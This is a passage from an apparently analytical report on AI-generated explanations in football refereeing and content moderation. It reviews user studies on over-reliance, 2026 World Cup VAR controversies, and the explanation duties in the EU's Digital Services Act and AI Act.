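In the example, the gain is 10 percentage points and the loss is 20, so the explanation helps overall only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

Referees can also make the same mistake as the model without being influenced by it. In the example, they got eight of the 20 clips wrong on their own. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe a method that accounts for this. People answer alone, see the model's verdict and then answer again. Researchers count how often people correct a wrong first answer after seeing a correct verdict, and how often they keep a correct first answer after seeing a wrong one.

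### Judging an answer without the image

Someone who can't see the image depends heavily on the explanation. For example, a blind person may ask a VLM about a photograph, or a player may receive the reasons for a card without the clip. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested whether two quality scores could help such readers decide when to believe a VLM.

In one of their examples, a VLM gave noon as the time of day in a photograph, citing a clock on a building and the shadows. The correct answer was afternoon. The shadows did not show what the VLM claimed, and the explanation did not give the time on the clock.

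The first score, Visual Fidelity, measures grounding. A language model turns the details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, and a VLM answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The noon explanation scored 0.50.

The second score, Contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer better than the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the answer options in the explanation, and another model estimates the probability P that the remaining text implies each option:

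Contrastiveness = P(chosen answer) / sum of P over all options

For the photograph, P was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and close to zero for the other two options, which gives a score of about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score of about 0.29, which suggests that the explanation is weak.

He and colleagues tested the scores on three VLMs and three sets of 500 questions. On average, the combined score was 0.16 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, compared with a gap of 0.10 for the best of three existing scores that ignore the image. But for GPT-4o on photographs taken by blind people, the combined score was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. This was partly because the answer key marked valid answers as wrong. An annotator inspected 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong answers with high Visual Fidelity and judged 12 of them valid. One was "downtown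 Toronto", for a photograph that the key described as showing tall buildings.

In the main user study, participants saw a question, a VLM's answer and its explanation, but not the image. They judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure. Half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 30 participants who judged ten answers each. These are the results for everyday photographs, with accuracy calculated only for people who made a decision:

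| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| A random number presented as confidence | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Both scores multiplied | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
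| Sentences on which details the checker confirmed | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% | 9.7% |

The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. Random numbers produced about two-thirds of that reduction, so much of it may have come from making people more doubtful. But random numbers led people to reject more correct answers and left accuracy almost unchanged. The combined score's ten-point advantage in accuracy over random numbers is therefore better evidence that it gave people useful information. Even with the combined score, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

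People seem to have responded to the size of the number rather than its meaning. Accuracy was 67.5% when He and colleagues labelled the combined score Visual Fidelity and 68.5% when they labelled it Contrastiveness. Sentences about individual details worked much better than the Visual Fidelity number. They would also be more practical for a VAR, because a sentence such as "the checker could not confirm that the defender left the ground" identifies what to look for in the clip.

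A second experiment showed people the answer first, then the explanation and finally a quality score or description. Pooling the seven groups that judged everyday photographs gives these figures:

| Information so far | People who made a decision | Accuracy of their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 29% | 59% |
| Answer and explanation | 76% | 61% |
| Answer, explanation and quality information | 93% | 63% |

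The explanation made people far more willing to decide, but their decisions were hardly more accurate. The questions they had first left undecided were probably harder, which would have lowered accuracy. They also earned bonuses only for their final answers, so they had less reason to decide earlier.

Visual Fidelity would suit refereeing because it could catch an explanation that describes a two-footed jump that never happened. Contrastiveness fits less well because it assumes one answer is correct. If referees split 60 to 40 between a yellow card and no card, an honest explanation should give some support to both, and would score poorly as a result. Neither score tests whether the explanation reflects what led to the verdict.

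### Cheap and expensive checks

He and colleagues cite four earlier studies, including the one by Sieker and colleagues, as evidence that plausible explanations mislead people. The clearest results on decisions come from another of the four, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people, 16 in each of five conditions, judge whether difficult factual claims were true. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

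| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 49% | Not stated |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | Not stated |

Overall accuracy rose from 59% with the claim alone to 74% with the explanation, about the same as with the passages (73%). People with explanations worked much faster, but when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. The study had no verdict-only condition, so some of both effects may have come from the verdict rather than the explanation.

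This tie with the passages depends on how often the model is right. Participants were eight points more accurate with the explanation than with the passages when ChatGPT was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the formula from the invented example, the explanation therefore helps more than the passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. X-VARS was right about severity on 62% of its test clips, so referees who reacted as these participants did would do better with evidence than with its explanations.

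People could catch some errors without any outside information. Among participants who saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41%). One explanation, for example, labeled a claim false but gave facts that supported it. Checking the passages took much longer. When people had both explanations and passages, they were 43% accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. This was between their accuracy with explanations alone and with passages alone, although neither difference was statistically significant.

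Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues had people with legal or administrative training check claims about confidentiality agreements under a time limit. The explanations were highlighted words or similar training examples, not written reasons. Once participants had seen the model's verdict and confidence, neither kind clearly helped. When the model was right, participants were right 87.0% of the time with highlights and 84.2% without. When it was wrong, they were right 14.8% of the time with highlights and 26.9% without. The last two figures would fit 4 out of 27 cases and 7 out of 26, so the drop could easily be due to chance. In every condition, people working with the model scored at least 9.6 points lower on F1 than the model alone.

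The fourth study, by Joshi and colleagues (2023), looked at written reasons for answers to questions. According to Si and colleagues, the reasons did not help people much, especially when they were misleading. He and colleagues also cite a study by González and colleagues (2021), in which explanations helped people detect errors in a system that answered factual questions.

The effort needed to check an explanation probably accounts for part of the difference between explanations that help and those that mislead. People can spot a contradiction while reading, but they need minutes to compare an explanation with ten passages or a long contract. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) suggests something similar about news classification. People in that study relied more on AI explanations, and the researchers think the effect might shrink if readers had more chance to verify the claims. These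 studies also differ in their tasks, participants and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of checking effort.

A VAR already has the video, so they can confirm a claim like "The boot hits the ankle, visible from the camera behind the goal at 14.2 seconds" within a few seconds. They can't check "The defender disregarded the danger" as quickly. A league could test whether including the time and camera angle helps by giving two groups of referees the same explanation, but adding those details for only one group.

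### Arguments for both verdicts

A moderator who sees only reasons for removing a post may not think of the reasons for keeping it. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested how far one-sided reasons can shift people's judgement. They prompted GPT-3, a language model that is now long out of date, to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and why it was not. A total of 2,400 people without special training took part. They rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with these averages:

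| Shown with the tweet | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both explanations | 3.14 | 3.97 |

For tweets labelled not hateful, the choice of explanation changed the average by 0.91 points. Showing both sides returned the average almost exactly to its level without any explanation.

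Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. That figure is less convincing, because they counted a tweet as misclassified if its majority label differed from the one given by people who saw no explanation. Each majority came from only three people, with different people in each round, and the original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so some labels would have changed even without explanations.

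Two-sided explanations also have drawbacks. Si and colleagues found that they raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to support the false side. Length is also a problem, as Wang and colleagues' more detailed two-sided explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 people rated the tweet without scrolling to the end.

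For the late slide, a short explanation might list speed and ankle contact as reasons for a yellow card, and the low boot and the attempt to play the ball as reasons for no card. That would suit a disputed tackle, but a system that always gave reasons for both sides would create unwarranted doubt about an obvious red card.

### Referees who decided with VARS

Referees have made decisions with help from an AI system, but without explanations. *Enhancing Football Refereeing with AI* (Held, Cioppa and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, describes an experiment with VARS, the classifier that outputs only labels. Each of the four conditions had 20 referees, who judged 25 incidents from several camera angles. Depending on the condition, they had no help, always saw VARS's output, saw it only when VARS was confident, or could ask for it.

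The abstract reports that referees with VARS were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and agreed with one another more. It gives no figures, doesn't compare the three ways of offering help, and doesn't separate cases where VARS was right from cases where it was wrong. So the referees may have become more accurate overall while also accepting more of VARS's mistakes, as in the invented example. The abstract also praises X-VARS's ability to explain decisions, but all four conditions concern VARS, so the experiment provides no evidence about explanations.

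VARS judged severity less accurately than the average referee in the earlier human study, but it can still help referees if its mistakes differ from theirs and they can tell when to ignore it. The abstract does not specify whether the answer key here came from the referee whose labels trained VARS. If it did, some of the gain in accuracy could come from referees learning to judge more like that person.

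Higher agreement is hard to interpret for a simpler reason, which is that referees who adopt the same system's verdicts can agree more often even if those verdicts are no better than their own. Suppose two referees agree with each other on half of the clips when they work alone, and each agrees with the system on half. If each then independently adopts the system's verdict on a random half of the clips, they will agree on 62.5% (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5).

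### Measuring help when experts disagree

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of content moderation, says that explanations should make moderators faster, more accurate and more consistent. It recommends reserving detailed reasons for hard cases. Accuracy is also hardest to define in those cases. For example, if referees split 60 to 40 over which card a tackle deserves, a referee who accepts a model's suggestion of either card is not over-relying on it.

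Even a task with supposedly definite answers can have this problem. In a small follow-up study, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave people only contract claims that the model had apparently got wrong. One of the researchers then reviewed 29 responses in which participants had commented on the highlights, and changed the official answer for 11 of them. This raised the participants' F1 score on the 29 responses from 34.9% to 79.4%, although their own answers stayed the same.

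A league should therefore measure over-reliance on clips where a panel nearly agrees, and use different measures for disputed ones:

| Possible benefit | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement between referees, with and without explanations | Everyone may copy the same verdict |
| Time | Seconds per decision | Referees may stop checking the clip |
| Better reasons | Other referees rate the reasons blind | Referees may repeat the model's wording |
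| Noticing a missed fact | Share of referees who report a contact that is visible from only one angle | Referees may also report events the model invented |

On disputed clips, the league can also measure how easily the model's explanations sway referees. It could show one group an explanation for a yellow card and another group an explanation for no card. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second choose yellow, the choice of explanation has moved the result by 30 percentage points. If both explanations describe the same events, the difference comes from their arguments rather than from any new fact. Wang and colleagues used one-sided explanations in much the same way with tweets.

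Noticing a missed fact is the easiest of these benefits to defend, because referees who disagree about "reckless" can still agree that the boot hit the ankle. The league could test this benefit by showing some referees only a pointer to the contact, without recommending a card or arguing for one. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a similar comparison for toxic conversations. Some participants saw only a verdict, while others saw a short excerpt and a sentence naming a pattern in it, such as promoting violence. If the pointer helps referees as much as a full explanation does, the league can leave out the verdict and avoid some of the risk of over-reliance.

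Time matters more to a VAR, who is holding up a match, than to a moderator with a queue of posts. Leaving easy cases to the model may save the most time. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate that experts would need 123 hours to review their whole test set and 14 hours to review only the model's mistakes. Reviewing only the mistakes would require another model to find them, and the best one they tried found 30%.

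The size of the experiment also depends on how often the model is wrong. To measure a change in over-reliance to within about ten percentage points, the league needs roughly 190 judgements of wrong verdicts in each condition, and more if referees or clips differ a lot. If the model is wrong on one clip in five, a random sample needs about 950 judgements per condition to include that many. The league can collect fewer judgements if it includes extra clips that the model got wrong and reweights the results, as with rare fouls in a rating study.

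## What explanations must do where trust is at stake

Referees in an experiment can replay the clip and compare the VLM's reasons with what they see. The player who gets the card, the crowd, and the user whose photograph a platform removes often can't make that comparison, and none of them chose the system that helped make the decision. They need an explanation that lets them find out whether the decision was proper, even if they distrust the decision-maker.

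### When reasons are most of what outsiders can check

The argument for demanding reasons is strongest when a decision has serious consequences, outsiders can't verify it, and a rule leaves it partly to discretion. A throw-in has too little at stake to need reasons. A goal-line call can decide a final, but a picture of the ball is enough to verify it. When a defender gets a second yellow card for a late sliding tackle, a picture can't show that the tackle was reckless, so people can only check or appeal the referee's reasons, such as which contact he saw and which term of Law 12 he applied.

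The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports. A referee who says he showed the card because the tackle was fast and hit the ankle commits himself, at least provisionally, to showing a card for the next fast tackle that hits an ankle. Players can hold him to that commitment, which he would not have made if he had shown the card without giving a reason.

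At the 2026 World Cup, FIFA suspended a ban on a US player after President Trump intervened. Karanasios and colleagues recount that critics objected to the lack of a clear explanation, and other countries asked for similar treatment. Without a stated reason, those countries couldn't work out whether their own cases were comparable, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was a defensible exception or a political favour.

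A competing view is that people should trust whatever demonstrably works. Alex John London (2019) argues this for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and its results were a better reason to use it than a plausible theory would have been. On this view, a league should publish its VLM's error rate and not worry much about the explanations the model writes.

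For factual decisions, that seems right. For fouls, the league can demonstrate accuracy only on the clear tackles, because referees disagree about the rest.

An error rate doesn't help the person who suffers the error. Suppose a moderation model removes a million posts and is right about 98% of them. About 20,000 users have wrongly lost a post, and none of them can use the error rate to show that their post was one of the mistakes. They could still appeal without knowing the reasons for the removal, and a reviewer judging the post afresh would catch plain mistakes, such as a toy gun taken for a real one. Appeals work less well when the outcome depends on something only the user knows, because without the reasons the user can't tell what information to supply.

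Other critics worry that explanations make people too trusting. The experiments on over-reliance found that people accept more wrong answers when a fluent explanation comes with them, and the explanation may not even need content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food. Explanations that conveyed no information produced about as much trust as real ones. The study is small, but it suggests that a league could reduce complaints by generating explanations, without improving its refereeing.

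This objection is a good reason to reject explanations that a sceptic can't check. It is weaker against explanations that name a moment in the clip, a clause of the rule or a comparable decision. A league needs test results to justify using a VLM at all, and it needs checkable reasons so that someone can dispute a particular card.

### Offside lines and foul calls

An offside graphic displays the measurement that decided the call. Iran lost a stoppage-time winner against Egypt at the 2026 World Cup because the scorer was offside by a toe. Sports Illustrated's *The 11 Most Controversial Refereeing Decisions at the 2026 World Cup* (2026) lists the decision but calls it correct under the rules. Even supporters who hated the rule could see that the officials had applied it.

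In Qatar's match against Switzerland, a penalty appeared to depend on an offside check, but viewers saw no graphic afterwards. FIFA later said that the officials had completed the check and that a technical fault had prevented the graphic from being shown. According to Karanasios and colleagues, the lack of information led fans and commentators to distrust the technology. If FIFA's account is right, people distrusted the technology even though the missing graphic had not made the decision less accurate.

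Viewers still have to take some measurements on trust. Croatia had a late equaliser against Portugal disallowed because a sensor in the ball registered a touch by Igor Matanović, which made the scorer offside. Dawn's *FIFA's embrace of technology backfires in controversy-riven World Cup* (2026) reports that the touch was not clear to the eye and that the ball did not noticeably change course. FIFA replied that the sensor can detect any slight contact. Viewers could not confirm that, but independent tests of the sensor could, because whether a player's hair brushed the ball is a matter of fact, so London's argument works well here.

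Replays cannot settle some disputes over fouls. When VAR disallowed a goal by Vinícius Júnior against Scotland, the argument was over whether slight contact with the defender amounted to a foul. Egypt's coach protested when VAR disallowed his team's goal against Argentina for a foul at the other end of the pitch. FIFA's Pierluigi Collina answered that the rules set no limit on the distance or time between a foul and a goal, and that "a foul is a foul". That explains why VAR could go back so far, but a supporter who thought the challenge was fair would still not know why it counted as a foul.

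A badly named reason can be worse than no reason. Robson (2026), in *What to know about new rules and technology*, says the sending-off of Switzerland's Breel Embolo puzzled fans, partly because the new rule behind it has a confusing name, "mistaken identity". The same label had caused trouble in the match between the United States and Paraguay, described in *驚きの事実* (2026), a report on the Japanese site of the football outlet Goal. The referee booked an American defender for a tackle. VAR then asked him to check for mistaken identity, and after watching the replay he cancelled the foul, gave the Americans a free kick and booked a Paraguayan for simulation (pretending to have been fouled). A former international referee objected that an identity check can only settle which player gets the card. Whether or not that objection is right, "mistaken identity" is a poor explanation for a decision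 that there was no foul.

Referees now also explain some decisions aloud. FIFA had them announce the results of VAR reviews over the stadium loudspeakers at the 2023 Women's World Cup, and IFAB later made such announcements an option for other competitions. In the first announcement in England, in January 2025, the referee told the crowd at Tottenham's match against Liverpool that Dominic Solanke had been offside.

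For offside, one sentence like that is a complete reason. For the late slide, the equivalent would be "After review, number 4 committed a reckless foul. Yellow card." That announcement includes the term from Law 12 but no facts. Adding "He arrived late, at speed, and caught the ankle" would give the crowd something to compare with the replay. A VLM could draft that sentence in seconds, but if the contact it described never happened, the whole stadium would hear the error before anyone corrected it.

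Officials also have more decisions to explain than they used to. Dawn reports 20 VAR interventions at the 2018 World Cup, fewer than 30 in 2022, and far more than either in the early stages of the 2026 tournament. *FIFA Makes Major VAR Change After World Cup Refereeing Backlash* (2026) reports that FIFA responded to criticism by putting a VAR official and a reserve inside each stadium from the quarter-finals. Until then, all reviews had come from a centre in Dallas. The new officials were there in case the connection failed, so their presence did not address the Egyptian coach's claim that the tournament was rigged. Better reasons from FIFA might not have addressed it either, since someone who suspects FIFA of bias will also suspect its explanations. An independent body that can see the evidence would have a better chance of persuading them.

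### The statement of reasons for a removed post

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The requirement also covers reduced visibility, withheld payments and suspended accounts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool that helps users understand a decision and potentially challenge it.

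Suppose a platform removes the earlier photograph of a man with a deep leg wound, captioned "Market Street, 9 a.m.", under the invented policy that allows such images only to inform people or condemn violence. Article 17 then determines what the statement has to cover:

| Required content | A good statement for this photograph |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | Removed permanently throughout the EU |
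| The facts and circumstances relied on | The image shows a deep wound, and the caption gives only a place and a time |
| Any use of automated means | A model found the post and decided to remove it |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why it applies | The policy bans severe injuries, and nothing in the post shows a purpose that would lift the ban |
| How to seek redress | A complaint to the platform, an out-of-court dispute body or a court |

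A generic statement usually falls short on the fourth row. "Your post breaks our rules on graphic content" cites a real rule, but the user can't tell that the case depended on the purpose of the post. The statement in the table lets the user reply that she was warning her neighbours about an explosion. Article 17 supports this reading, because it requires the information to be specific enough for users to use their means of redress effectively. If she complains, Article 20 bars the platform from deciding the complaint by automated means alone.

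Platforms also send these statements to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined about 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, or about 41 per second. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that most of the decisions were automated.

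The evidence on quality is discouraging. *The DSA Transparency Database* compared the submissions with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. *Automated Transparency* (2024) combined legal analysis with a study of the data. It found some gains in transparency but concluded that compliance "remains problematic", partly because the structure of the database leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined data quality after the Commission had harmonised the platforms' separate transparency reports. Those reports contain totals, so they can't show whether any one user got a proper reason.

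None of this tests whether the statements are true of the posts. The database leaves out the content, so a researcher can find a wrong date or a missing field but can't check whether the photograph showed a wound. The platforms could run that test, and so could the independent auditors that the DSA requires very large platforms to hire. They could draw 500 removals at random and have moderators check each statement against the post and the policy. If 10% of the sampled statements misdescribed the post, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points.

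### What Article 86 of the AI Act grants

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) includes the full wording of Article 86, which gives the right to a person who meets all of these conditions:

- An organisation that uses an AI system (the "deployer") made a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output.
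- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

That person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A league that uses a VLM, rather than the company that trained it, would therefore have to give the explanation. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

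Annex III covers areas such as education, employment, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. It lists neither football refereeing nor ordinary content moderation, so the defender with the yellow card has no claim under Article 86, and a user whose post is removed has to rely on the DSA. The same VLM could fall under the Act in another role, however, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance in work-related relationships. If a league used the model to grade its referees and dropped those with low grades, those referees might well have a right to an explanation.

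The timetable is easy to misread. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed some of its provisions:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General start date, which covers Article 86 | 2 August 2026, unchanged |
| Classification and main duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| The same for AI in regulated products such as toys | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

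The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives the general date as unchanged. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August, but it refers to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 covers operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, these provisions leave the right with little to apply to for now, and perhaps for longer where a system isn't significantly redesigned, though a court could read them more generously. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

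### Which kind of explanation the law asks for

A legal duty to give reasons can require a justification under the rule, a causal account of the decision, or both. Suppose a moderation model removed the photograph because of a watermark from an account that often posts violence, then wrote that the wound broke the policy. That text may be an adequate justification, because the policy does ban severe injuries. But Article 17 also requires the platform to state the facts it relied on, so on a strict reading the statement does not meet that requirement because it omits the watermark.

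Article 86 has a similar mixture. The "role of the AI system" is causal, though an organisation could describe it in general terms, for example that the model recommended a removal and a moderator confirmed it. The "main elements of the decision" could mean the grounds that support it or the factors that produced it. EU data protection law leans towards the second meaning for fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

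If courts read Article 86 the same way, a VLM's written reasons won't be enough by themselves, because a model can give reasons it didn't use to reach its decision. The deployer would need records of the input and the model version, and would have to test cues such as the watermark across many posts and on the disputed one.

### Whether reasons make an adverse decision easier to accept

Researchers who study procedural fairness ask why people accept decisions that go against them. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Residents' views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. But fair procedure includes being heard and treated with respect, so the study doesn't isolate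 the effect of giving reasons.

*To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) comes closer. It combines 54 samples from studies of explanations, many of them about workplaces. People who received explanations judged decisions to be fairer and cooperated more, especially when the outcome was unfavourable. Excuses, in which the decision-maker denies full responsibility, worked better than justifications, in which the decision-maker accepts responsibility and defends the decision. This is a concern for anyone introducing a VLM, because "the system flagged it" is an excuse and might calm people more than a proper account of the rule would.

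There is less evidence on automated decisions, but some of it supports the same conclusion. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec varied how much students learned about an algorithm that adjusted their grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. When the explanation included more detail, their trust fell again. Students whose grades met their expectations were equally trusting with or without an explanation. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues compared several styles of explanation for decisions such as loans and insurance. The style clearly affected how just people thought the decisions were mainly when they saw several styles and could compare them. Someone whose post has just been removed normally can't make that comparison.

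Two studies of Reddit cover moderation itself. *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users shortly after a post of theirs was removed. More than a third did not understand why, and those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that users who got explanations had fewer posts removed later. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. In both studies, communities that explain removals may also differ in other ways, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference in outcomes.

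Greater acceptance is only good news if the decisions are right. A platform could measure this with appeals. In an invented example, it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly:

| Statement given | Appeals against correct removals (900) | Appeals against wrong removals (100) | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Specific | 90 | 40 | 31% |
| Soothing but empty | 90 | 10 | 10% |

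The specific statement reduces the total number of appeals from 200 to 130, and the soothing statement reduces it to 100, so a platform that counted only complaints would prefer the soothing one. But the specific statement doubles the number of wrongly treated users who appeal, while the soothing one halves it. The studies above measured perceived fairness, trust or later behaviour, and none of these measures can distinguish the two statements.

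### What each recipient needs

A VAR or moderator who has not yet decided needs the least text. Pointing out a physical contact or a missing fact may be enough. Persuasive reasons are risky at this stage because the decision-maker is the last person who can stop an error before it takes effect.

Once a decision is made, the player or user needs to know which facts counted, which rule applied and what could have changed the result. Plain language matters more here than completeness, as Kizilcec's findings on overloaded students suggest. The explanation should include instructions for appealing, where an appeal is possible. It should also disclose whether the case was close, because appeals in close cases are the ones a platform most needs to hear, even though it may fear attracting them.

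An appeal body should examine the evidence and reach its own view before reading the model's reasons, for the same reason that raters should record a verdict first. It also needs the exact input, the versions of the rule and the model, and a record of what the human reviewer changed, none of which the user ever sees. The clip and Law 12 can usually settle a complaint that one card was wrong, but a complaint that the model is harsher on one team requires evidence of what drives its verdicts across many matches.

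The public can't read millions of explanations, and a league can pick its best one to show on television. People outside the case learn more from error rates for each type of decision, the results of tests with planted cues, and a random sample of explanations that independent referees have checked. For a disputed tackle, the league could also publish how a panel of referees voted. A supporter who thought the tackle didn't deserve a card could then see, for example, that seven of fifteen referees agreed.
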